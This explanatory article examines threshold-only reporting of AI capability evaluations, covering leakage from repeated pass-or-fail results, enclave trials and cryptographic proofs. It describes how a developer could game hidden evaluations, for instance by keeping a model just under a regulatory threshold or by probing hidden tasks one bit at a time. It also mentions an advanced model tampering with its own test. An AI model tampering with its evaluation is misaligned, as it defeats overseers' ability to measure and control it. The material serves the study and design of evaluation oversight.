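# Threshold-only reporting of AI capability evaluations: what repeated pass-or-fail results reveal

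## What a threshold-only report is and what it is meant to hide

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as find a flaw in software or plan a laboratory procedure. The result is usually a number, such as the share of tasks the model solved. A threshold-only report states only whether that number reached a chosen level. It is meant to warn safety researchers and regulators that a model has a dangerous ability without giving the developer a measure it could use to make the model more capable.

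Toby Shevlane and colleagues sketched the idea in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), as part of a policy for sharing results between rival AI companies. A company would report when its model had crossed certain dangerous-capability thresholds. It would set the thresholds high to avoid sharing fine detail, and wait until deployment to share more. The proposal takes up three sentences in a longer discussion of hazards, and doesn't cover how to produce such a report or what a company might learn from a long run of them.

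### The parties, the test and the result

The developer is the organisation that builds the model and can change it in response to results. The evaluator owns or runs the test, and acts as a trusted intermediary when others rely on its word. Outsiders here are everyone else who might see a result, including regulators, safety researchers, rival developers and the public.

The evaluator holds a hidden test set, meaning tasks and answers that the developer cannot see. Suppose the set has 400 tasks and the evaluator requires a model to solve at least 200, or 50%, to pass. A threshold-only report withholds the graded score, which is the number or percentage of tasks solved, so a model that solves 200 tasks gets the same report as one that solves 390.

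"Pass" here means that the model has the capability, so passing is a bad result when the capability is dangerous. Usage varies in the literature. In *Coordinated pausing*, a proposal for AI companies to halt work together when one of them finds something dangerous, Alaga and Schuett (2023) write that a model with dangerous capabilities "fails" its evaluations.

A threshold can also take forms other than a percentage. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives three possible forms for the ability to discover software vulnerabilities: a test score, the number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or performance at high-school level. A computer can check a score or a count against a fixed line, but a person has to judge what counts as "high-school level", so the report's reliability depends on that person's judgement.

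A fail is also weaker evidence than a pass. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations establish only lower bounds on capability, because a model that fails a task may have lacked the right prompting or tools. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of memory bugs called buffer overflows. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. An evaluator using a 50% threshold would have reported a fail and then a pass for the same model, and readers of the first report could not have known whether it scored 5% or 49%.

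### Controlling who learns what

The general idea behind such reports is older than AI evaluation. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) named it structured transparency and introduced terms for describing it. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, on who may learn what, when, and for what use. The secret ballot is an ancient example, since the public learns the count and nobody learns who voted for whom. Similarly, the handler of a bomb-sniffing dog learns that a bag is safe and nothing else about its contents.

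Much of the difficulty comes from what Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem. Someone who shows a doorman a driver's licence to prove their age also reveals everything else on the card. A graded score has the same problem. A regulator may need to know only whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the score also shows by how much, how much the result has changed since the last version, and whether the developer's latest change helped.

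Nuclear inspectors faced this problem before AI evaluators did. Useful radiation measurements of a classified object are themselves classified, so an inspector cannot read the detector directly. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, an arms-control paper, describes the remedy. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes equipment that compares the classified measurement with an unclassified threshold behind an "information barrier" and shows the inspector a green or red light. A threshold-only report is similar, but it must also hide information from the party being evaluated. An AI developer does not know its model's score on a hidden test and must not learn it from the report, whereas the party under nuclear inspection already knows what its own object contains.

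*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) later applied the framework to AI, again focusing on how to direct information to agreed purposes rather than simply grant or refuse access.

The discussion below relies on two terms from the 2020 paper. Input privacy means that parties can process information without seeing it. Output privacy means that the recipient of a result cannot work backwards from it to the hidden inputs. A sealed envelope provides input privacy, because the postman carries the letter without reading it, but it doesn't limit what the recipient can deduce from the letter.

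### Three things that can leak

Leakage is whatever someone can infer about the hidden test set or the score from the reports they receive. It helps to distinguish three kinds of leakage in threshold-only reporting, because each involves information that must be kept from different people.

Test items can leak to the developer, who can then train on them, either deliberately or because they end up in a later training set. The score then no longer measures the ability. The graded score can also leak to outsiders. Shevlane and colleagues worry that a published result could spur investment in weapons programmes, or that a rival could learn that it is behind and cut back on safety to catch up. Finally, the developer can get an optimisation signal, which is information about which change to the model would raise the hidden score. A developer could also use that information to lower the score and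 keep a model just under a line that would trigger regulation.

A protocol can close one of these leaks and leave another open. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated computer whose operator cannot read what runs inside it. The developer does not see the prompts, and the evaluator does not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The enclave then releases aggregate metrics to recipients the parties have agreed on beforehand. This gives both sides strong input privacy. But if the developer is among the recipients, it still gets a graded score for every version it submits, and keeping the prompts secret does not weaken that signal. The design is meant to address a different problem, contamination of the test set.

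The table works through some arrangements for the 400-task test, assuming in each enclave case that the enclave does its job.

| Arrangement | Test items, to the developer | Score, to outsiders | Optimisation signal, to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator sends tasks through the developer's ordinary interface and publishes pass or fail | Exposed, since the developer can log them | Pass or fail only | Strong: the developer can rerun the logged tasks itself |
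| Enclave; exact score goes to the developer alone | Hidden | Hidden | Strong: a number for every version |
| Enclave; exact score goes to the public | Hidden | Exposed | Strong, since the developer reads it too |
| Enclave; pass or fail goes to the developer after each version | Hidden | Hidden | Weak for one version, and it may build up |
| Enclave; pass or fail goes to a regulator alone | Hidden | Pass or fail, to the regulator | None until the regulator visibly acts |

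The first row is the easiest to overlook. An evaluator that publishes only pass or fail could still reveal the whole test, because the leak happens while the model is answering.

### Bits, entropy and gradients

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely than the other, the reply is less of a surprise and carries less than a bit on average. Entropy is the measure of that average. For a report that comes out as a pass with probability *p*, it is

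H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

If a developer thinks a pass and a fail are equally likely, it can expect to learn one bit of information from the report. If it puts the chance of a pass at 5%, it can expect about 0.29 bits, and at 1%, about 0.08. A report on a threshold far above what current models can do therefore reveals almost nothing as long as everyone expects a fail.

The graded score in the example can take 401 values, from 0 to 400, so it carries at most about 8.6 bits of information. A list of which tasks the model solved carries up to 400 bits. But the amount of information is a poor guide to how useful it is. A single bit showing that a batch of chemistry papers pushed a model over the threshold could be more useful to a developer than an exact score for a model it has already retired.

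It matters whether the developer can react between reports. A developer that fixes three models in advance and submits them all learns one fact about each. If it instead submits one model, sees a fail, changes the training data and submits the result, the second model is an adaptive submission, meaning a version chosen in light of earlier reports. *nostalgebraist's shortform* describes a similar loop in its reading of the Claude 4 system card, which Anthropic published with the model. In its account, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to steer training until most of the tests passed. Those were tests of good behaviour, so Anthropic wanted passes, but the same worry applies to capability evaluations. Once a developer selects for a test result, that result stops being independent evidence about the model.

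An adaptive developer would most like to have a gradient. Every possible setting of a model's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. A small step from any point may raise or lower the hidden score, and a gradient here means a direction in which the score rises. Design choices, such as the mix of training data or the length of training, can be treated the same way.

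A graded score helps a developer find changes that improve the model's results. If a change takes the model from 180 solved tasks to 186, the developer sees a gain of six and tries more of the same. Threshold-only reports would show two fails. The result becomes a pass only when the model crosses the threshold, for example by going from 198 to 203. Even then, the developer cannot be sure that the change to the model was responsible. If a model has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 400 tasks, its total varies from run to run with a standard deviation of ten.

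### Choices that decide how much a report gives away

"Threshold-only" describes a family of arrangements, and the members differ a good deal in what they reveal.

What a threshold-only report hides depends partly on who receives it. Alaga and Schuett consider a mutual auditor, a single organisation that tests several developers' models and notifies all of them when one model turns out to be dangerous. The audit contracts would have to give it the right to do so. Every participant then gets the warning but also learns that a rival has reached the threshold, which is the competitive hazard that Shevlane and colleagues describe. Reporting only to a regulator avoids this until the regulator does something that the developers can see. If it orders a halt to deployment a week after a test, they can infer that the model reached the threshold.

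A developer that gets a report on every training snapshot has many more chances to compare versions than one that gets a single report before release. But infrequent reports delay warnings, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* presents continuous review of deployed models as the ideal. An evaluator can compromise by setting a query budget, which limits how many reports it issues before retiring the hidden test set.

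The threshold can be public or secret, fixed or movable. A movable threshold is dangerous because repeated reports can reveal the exact score. Suppose that a developer can resubmit one model and have it checked against a different threshold each time, and that the model gives the same answers on every run. The developer asks whether the model solved at least 200 tasks, then at least 100 or 300 depending on the reply, and keeps halving the range. Nine threshold-only reports are enough to identify the model's score among the 401 possible scores from 0 to 400.

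An evaluator that moves the threshold also creates a problem for outsiders, because it could look at the score first and then decide what counts as a pass. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives full credit only to model reports that state which score ranges would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator defined those ranges before or after the test. Its strongest criteria are a "rule in" threshold, above which the capability is very probably present, and a "rule out" threshold, below which it is very probably absent. Using both gives three possible outcomes, which separates a clear fail from an unclear one with only a small increase in the most information a result can carry, from one bit to about 1.6.

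Some developers don't set a numerical threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which states that no fixed set of metrics would currently be sufficient, so experts must weigh the evidence. The reviewers accept that this may be true but still want the company to publish its current working thresholds, so that outsiders can predict what will trigger a response. Keeping the threshold secret would make a developer's search harder, but it would also leave readers unsure what a model had passed.

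A threshold-only report can give one outcome for each task, for each group of tasks, or for the whole set. If the evaluator reports an outcome for each of 400 tasks, the developer can see which ones switch from fail to pass as it changes the model, even if it never reads the tasks. A single outcome for the whole set removes that detail. The evaluator might instead report outcomes for four groups of 100 tasks, divided by subject, so that a regulator can see whether the danger lies in chemistry or in hacking, but the developer would also find that information useful.

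### The case for withholding scores, and the main objection

Threshold-only reporting responds to the worry that a good test of a dangerous ability is also a good guide to building it. In a forum thread titled *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, the person asking says that a benchmark of machine-learning research skill looks most valuable to someone building an AI to do that research, since it shows where to improve. A commenter in another thread, *What's the deal with evals*, says that evaluations also motivate laboratories by giving them more scores to raise. A threshold-only report would withhold most of the detail about scores but still show whether a model had crossed the danger threshold.

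Threshold-only reporting would also deprive people working on safety of useful information. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on how companies should run such tests, points out that published results inform observers and hold a company to account for how it interprets them and responds. Shevlane and colleagues want evaluations that span a wide range of difficulty and ideally yield a quantitative score, so that researchers can watch a model approach a danger threshold. If a model fails with 199 tasks, reporting only the fail doesn't show that the next version will probably pass. An evaluator could give the graded score to a few trusted researchers and only the pass-or-fail result to everyone else, but would then have to trust more people.

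The main objection is that the developer hardly needs the evaluator's score, because it can run its own tests on every snapshot, as often as it likes, and get exact numbers. Participants in the benchmark thread argue that laboratories already have internal benchmarks, that a lack of benchmarks isn't holding up progress, and that public benchmarks mostly help the rest of society see what is going on. If they are right, hiding the score from developers who already have that information also leaves outsiders without it. Nobody in the thread offers measurements for either side.

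As the objection says, a report can withhold only what the hidden test adds to the developer's own tests, which is very little when their results closely match. It can withhold more where the developer lacks the expertise to write the tasks, as might happen with classified knowledge about weapons, or where the developer's own tests have become unreliable because the model was trained on them. This second problem is common enough to matter. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of benchmark data in the training of roughly half of 31 models. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) make a related case for audit prompts that the developer never sees and so cannot "teach to".

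In the 400-task example, a developer whose own tests reliably put the model at 40% learns almost nothing from a fail. But if those tests have leaked into the model's training data and show 65%, the developer can infer from the same fail that its own numbers are probably too high, even though the report was meant to give it no help with measurement.

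## Trials of secure enclaves for confidential evaluation

Since 2024, at least three projects have used secure enclaves to try to test a model without showing the tasks to its developer or the weights to the evaluator.

### How an enclave runs a private model on a private test

A secure enclave's protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the processor. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues describe how to use that private key to build a confidential test.

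Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. A cloud company could remove the memory from its own machine and still be unable to read the model or the tasks. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk.

Encryption doesn't stop the software inside the enclave from sending the tasks to the developer, so both sides need to know what that software is. In the measurement step, which happens as the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing control to it, from the firmware up to the evaluation program. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The chip then signs the collected hashes to produce the attestation, a statement of which software is running.

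Before sending anything, each side checks the chip's signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also checks that the attestation contains a random number it just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave generated when it started, and each side uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

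A matching hash proves only that the enclave is running some fixed program. To find out which program, someone has to rebuild it from public source code and get an identical file, which is possible only if the build is reproducible. One honest person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

Next, both sides approve the code. The developer supplies the code that runs the model and the evaluator supplies the code that runs the test, and either may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list might include the basic arithmetic of PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, but nothing that can open a network connection. Each side can also upload a fake model or a fake test for the other to practise on.

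Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code, sends the result to the recipients they chose, and shuts down. Whoever rented the machine has no extra power except to switch it off.

### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that builds privacy software, ran the first of the three trials in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI developer Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial, a rehearsal that used no secret models or data. GPT-2, an old public language model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and used an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) with enclave support.

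A researcher wrote the evaluation code against fake versions of the model and data. Staff at both organisations then reviewed and signed the code through PySyft, OpenMined's software for managing such approvals. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Loading the model and data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent nearly 27 minutes preparing and approving the computation.

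The team regards that delay as a problem to solve, and for most evaluations it is. But the delay helps protect threshold-only reports, because a developer that must negotiate every run cannot request hundreds of reports a day. That protection would disappear if the two sides approved the code once and the developer could then swap in new weights without further approval.

### What the protection costs

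The pilot was too small to show much about running costs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured them with a prototype on Amazon's enclave service. The service offered no GPU, so they used four ordinary processor cores. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model from Meta, compressed to four bits per weight to fit into the available memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; XSum, a summarization task; and ToxicChat, which tests whether a model produces toxic replies.

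The table compares the enclave with three ordinary machines. A token is a fragment of text, about four characters long on average in English.

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
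| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the four cores by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it required a larger machine, some of which had to be set aside for the host system. The lack of a GPU raised the cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues say in their summary that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but based on their own prices, it cost about 48 times as much. The lower figure matches the cost of the four cores without an enclave.

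If each answer in the running example's 400-task test takes 1,000 tokens, then at these speeds the test would take about 60 hours and cost about $23 in the enclave, compared with 33 minutes and 48 cents on the GPU. That would be workable for a regulator testing one small model before release, but unworkable for a large model that spends hours on each task.

Enclaves on GPUs should be much cheaper, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version to cost as little as five times the ordinary price. NVIDIA is more optimistic. The published accounts of both OpenMined trials cite its estimate of less than 5% overhead for the H100, but neither includes a measurement to check it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal performance on its newer Blackwell chips.

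### The first test of a proprietary model

The third trial used assets that their owners actually wanted to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The trial tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, on prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. No model had previously processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime.

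Google streamed the weights into an enclave on its own cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing organisation, handled the prompts and graded the answers. In a second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw harmful content from the same model in a Singaporean context. The announcement and the technical report give neither the scores nor the number of prompts for either test. They show that the organisations could agree to run such a test, but not what it found.

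Trask and colleagues admit three gaps in the protection. The first is that AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model and handled AVERI's prompts. The agreed-list method requires code built from open-source parts, and rewriting Gemini's software that way would have taken too much engineering work for the project. The researchers told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

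The operating system inside the enclave had a different weakness. Google publishes the expected hashes, so an outsider can confirm that the enclave ran the system Google published, but cannot independently confirm that this system came from the public source code. Outsiders have validated the build process, but each build also takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file.

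Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for enclaves is that someone using a rented machine is safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire against them. Here Google was also the cloud company and the owner of the model under test.

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." This is a fair description of the design, which protects well against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a server log and later in training data. But the evaluator still had to trust Google not to cheat deliberately. An evaluator with more at stake, such as a government testing for weapons knowledge, could reasonably ask for another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

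### Trust in the hardware

Even with all three gaps closed, users would still have to trust the chip. If its secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, an attacker could forge attestations. The chip's lowest layers of software are also closed-source, so users have to trust the company that wrote them. Trask and colleagues point out that this software is the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to tamper with it to target one of them.

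Attackers can also learn from an enclave without breaking its encryption, through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a computation takes or how much encrypted data crosses a wire. Researchers have found side channels, and more active attacks, in several generations of enclave hardware. Once a flaw is known, attestation lets users refuse to send data to a machine whose hashes show an affected version. The 2024 team expects new side channels when a model is spread over many GPUs, because the timing of messages between the GPUs could reveal something about the model. The largest models need many GPUs, and no trial has yet tested an enclave at that scale.

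Schnabl and colleagues explain that running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers makes the result more trustworthy, because readers can choose which manufacturer's attestation to believe. But it also puts the weights and tasks in several places, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could catch an advanced model tampering with its own test, because the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the mechanism they describe measures software as it loads, and NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. Detecting a change made during a test would require further checks while the software runs.

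### What left the enclave

The trials put most of their effort into protecting what went in. They differed a good deal in what they let out.

| Trial | What left the enclave | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 pilot, 2024 | A result whose form the published account does not give | The researcher who started the run |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | One overall score for each benchmark, with an attestation | Anyone, through a public log |
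| Gemini with AVERI, 2026 | The model's answers, encrypted | AVERI, whose staff decrypted and graded them |
| Gemini with Singapore's institute, 2026 | Not described in the technical report | Not stated |

No trial is known to have released only a single pass-or-fail bit. The Gemini test with AVERI was the furthest from a threshold-only report, since the evaluator received the full text of the answers. The project's diagram shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator, but according to the account of the experiment, AVERI staff read the outputs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either test. Once AVERI had the answers, though, the enclave could not control what AVERI told Google.

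The design in *Attestable Audits* publishes a graded score in a public log, where the developer and everyone else can see it. It also attaches the score to each reply that a user later gets from the model, as proof that the audited model produced the reply. It is still the closest of the three to a threshold-only system, because the audit code reduces hundreds of answers to one number before anything leaves the enclave.

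### Changing the result to one bit

Replacing that number with a single bit would take very little programming, though the rest of the evaluation would need larger changes. In the 400-task example, the approved code would count the solved tasks and return "pass" if there were at least 200 and "fail" otherwise. Trask and colleagues mention a similar program that two millionaires could run in an enclave to find out who is richer without revealing their balances.

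AVERI's staff graded the answers by reading them, but a threshold-only system would have to grade them inside the enclave. This is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for a laboratory plan, which might need a second AI model as the grader. The grading rules would also matter more, because nobody could look at the answers afterwards. The compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, but 57.4% when Schnabl and colleagues excluded replies that their program could not read as A, B, C or D. A 55% threshold falls between these scores, so the result would have depended on whether those replies were counted.

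Chance could also decide whether a model passes. The first three rows of the cost table come from the same compressed model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between them to randomness in how the model picks its words. With a threshold of 50%, two of those runs would have passed and one would have failed. The uncompressed model on the GPU would have passed with 58.9%. A reader who saw only the fail could not tell that compression had probably lowered the model's score by several points.

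The threshold should be part of the measured code, so that changing it changes the hash and readers can check that the evaluator did not alter it after seeing a result. If the program instead takes the threshold as an input, the hash stays the same for every threshold, and a developer allowed to choose the threshold could find the exact score by repeatedly halving the range.

The designers would also need to prevent less obvious leaks. An error message that names the task on which the program crashed reveals more than a pass or fail. So does the running time if the program stops once it has counted 200 solved tasks, because a strong model would finish early. The party that rented the machine could work out the running time from its bill. The program could avoid the timing leak by always running all 400 tasks and releasing the result at a fixed hour.

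A one-bit result also helps protect the developer's model weights. Evaluation code with a hidden flaw or a hidden purpose might copy part of the weights into its output. A pass or fail can leak at most one bit this way, far less than a page of results could.

### Why the enclave doesn't limit repeated answers

An enclave ensures that the agreed program runs and that only the agreed output leaves. It cannot detect what a recipient could infer from that output. In the terms of the 2020 structured transparency paper, the enclave provides input privacy, while output privacy depends on which program the parties approve and how often they run it.

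A developer that retrains its model between two tests can still compare the reports outside the enclave, even if both runs were confidential and both attestations were valid.

A dishonest developer could use the reports to learn what the hidden tasks contain. If its model is good enough to pass easily, and the code running the model can store earlier tasks, the developer could program that code to answer everything wrongly unless the first task mentions a certain chemical. The developer can then tell from the pass or fail whether it does, and a new version of the code can test for something else. Each report reveals at most one bit, but the encryption does not prevent this leak. Careful review of the code could catch the trick, and restarting the model before every task would make it harder. In the Gemini trial, AVERI could not have reviewed all of the code, though the answers went to AVERI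 and not to Google.

Shutting the enclave down after each test protects the weights and tasks but makes repeated testing harder to manage. The next enclave starts with empty memory, so it has no record of how many times the developer has already submitted. A query budget therefore requires someone outside the enclave to keep count. PySyft's approval step would let an evaluator refuse a run, and the public log in *Attestable Audits* would let outsiders count the audits.

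Other hidden-testing schemes have also concentrated on protecting inputs. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers who take part learn how their models perform across several subjects and how they compare with others. This feedback suits a programme meant to help developers understand their models, and it includes the graded scores that a threshold-only report would withhold. NIST is also working with OpenMined to run evaluations with PySyft that protect both developers and the owners of test data, and it plans to use the lessons in voluntary standards. Those standards could specify what an evaluation may release and to whom, as well as how to protect the input data.

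## Cryptographic protocols that output only pass or fail

An enclave protects its inputs only if the chip and its manufacturer are trustworthy. Cryptographic protocols can protect the inputs on ordinary computers that each party owns.

### The millionaires' problem

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing what they own. In his solution the millionaires exchange encrypted messages, so they don't have to trust a third machine like the enclave Trask and colleagues describe. His method was an early example of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn nothing beyond that result.

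Comparing a score with a threshold is the same problem. Suppose an evaluator has marked a model's answers and found that it solved 203 of 400 tasks, while a regulator has chosen a secret threshold of 200. The following protocol is simpler than most practical ones but shows how they can compare the two numbers.

The regulator makes a table with one entry for each possible score from 0 to 400. It writes 0 next to every score below 200 and 1 next to every score of 200 or more. It then encrypts each entry separately and sends all 401 to the evaluator, in order. The evaluator can't tell the zeros from the ones, so it doesn't learn the threshold. It takes the entry for 203, scrambles it so that the regulator can't tell which entry it was, and sends it back. The regulator decrypts it, finds a 1 and announces a pass.

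A standard encryption method called ElGamal makes the scrambling possible. It uses arithmetic modulo a large prime and a public number g. The regulator picks a secret number x and publishes h = gˣ. To encrypt a bit b, it picks a random number r and computes the pair

(gʳ, hʳ · gᵇ).

To decrypt the pair, the regulator divides the second number by the first raised to the power x. This leaves gᵇ, which equals 1 if the bit was 0 and g if the bit was 1. The evaluator scrambles the pair by picking its own random number s and multiplying the first number by gˢ and the second by hˢ. The new pair looks unrelated to the old one but still decrypts to gᵇ, because scrambling only changes r to r + s.

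A regulator could cheat by filling each entry with its corresponding score, so that the returned entry would decrypt to 203. To rule this out, the evaluator can demand a proof that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the table switches from 0 to 1 only once. But the regulator has no similar protection against a false score. If the evaluator takes the entry for 150 instead of 203, the protocol will compare 150 with the threshold.

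The parties could avoid relying on the evaluator's count by running the test inside a secure computation. The developer would supply the weights, the evaluator would supply the tasks and answer key, and the computation would output only a pass or fail. This would produce the report described at the start, with the tasks and the score hidden from the developer.

The obstacle to using these protocols is the extra computation and communication they require. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that multi-party computation adds significant overhead to running a language model, much of it from messages between the parties. The main alternative is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets one computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can require orders of magnitude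 more computation than the original task.

### Proving a pass in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the running example, the statement would be that a particular model solved at least 200 of a particular set of 400 tasks.

The developer starts by publishing a commitment to the model's weights, which prevents it from changing them later and keeps them hidden from everyone else. A plain hash would not hide the weights well enough. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that compressed weights take only a small range of values, so an auditor could guess a row of them and recompute the commitment to confirm the guess. Its design prevents this by mixing a random number into each row's commitment. The evaluator can commit to the test set in the same way, so that it can't swap tasks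 later.

In the protocol, the auditor reveals the test only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't tune the model to the tasks. The developer then runs the model and proves that it did so correctly.

The proof system turns the run into equations about whole numbers. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets someone verify a very large sum without adding it up. The sum includes a polynomial's value for every way of setting its n variables to 0 or 1, so it has 2ⁿ terms. The prover claims that the total is c.

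In the first round, the prover adds up the terms while leaving one variable free, and sends the checker the polynomial in that variable. The checker confirms that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to c. It then picks a random number and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value at that number, which is a claim about a sum with one fewer variable. After n rounds, the checker needs only one value of the original polynomial.

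A prover who starts with a false total must send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree μ agree at at most μ points, so the random number will almost certainly expose the difference. If the arithmetic allows F numbers, a false claim survives every round with probability at most μn/F. In the design by Liang and colleagues, μ is at most 4, n is at most 23 and F is about 2²⁵⁵, so the probability is below 2⁻²⁴⁸ for any one sum. For operations other than simple sums, such as exponentials, the proof shows that each result appears in a public table.

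Proving that the score reached the threshold adds very little to this work. Let c now stand for the hidden number of correct answers. The developer proves that c − 200 is not negative by writing it with eight binary digits:

c − 200 = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 128b₇, where bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 for each digit.

The condition on the right forces every digit to be 0 or 1. If the model solved 203 tasks, the difference is 3 and the digits are easy to find. If it solved 199, the difference is −1, which becomes a huge number modulo a large prime, and eight digits cannot express it. The developer should also have to prove a fail, by writing 199 − c in the same way. Otherwise it could hide a pass by claiming that the model had failed, or by never sending a proof.

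Published designs come close to threshold-only reporting, but they reveal more than a pass or fail. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a final proof that hides the individual answers and releases only an overall result, such as accuracy. In the protocol by Liang and colleagues, the auditor accepts a result if it falls within a chosen band, but also sees the exact value.

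The larger problem is that the developer produces the proof in both designs, so it sees the tasks and can calculate the exact score. The proof can hide that score from everyone else, including rivals, but the developer still gets an optimisation signal.

An evaluator that has the model's weights could produce the proof itself. If the weights are public, it could run the test privately and prove to everyone that the model passed, without revealing the tasks or the score. For a proprietary model, the evaluator would have to obtain the weights first, or use multi-party computation or an enclave instead.

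### Measured costs

South and colleagues built their proofs with ezkl, a tool that converts many kinds of model into equations. The largest language model they timed was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Proving one token took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB key file. At that speed, 400 one-token answers would take nearly 13 days.

Systems designed for language models made proofs faster to produce. The best known, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to check the proof, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system that can prove a run of the smaller model GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

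The largest model with a reported proving time is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Merbaum and colleagues report that Anthropic's FlashProve needs 58.8 seconds on one H100 to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies from models with about 32 billion parameters, but does not hide the weights.

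| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 46 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2, 7 billion | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds, estimated | Yes, by design |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds | Yes |
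| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, prompt included | 92.5 seconds | No |

These times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they show the trend better than they rank the systems. The zkLLMPoT figure is also weaker than the others because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on made-up data and added up the results, rather than proving a complete run of a real 13-billion-parameter model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a framework for a still larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The framework divides the computation into small pieces and merges their proofs into one.

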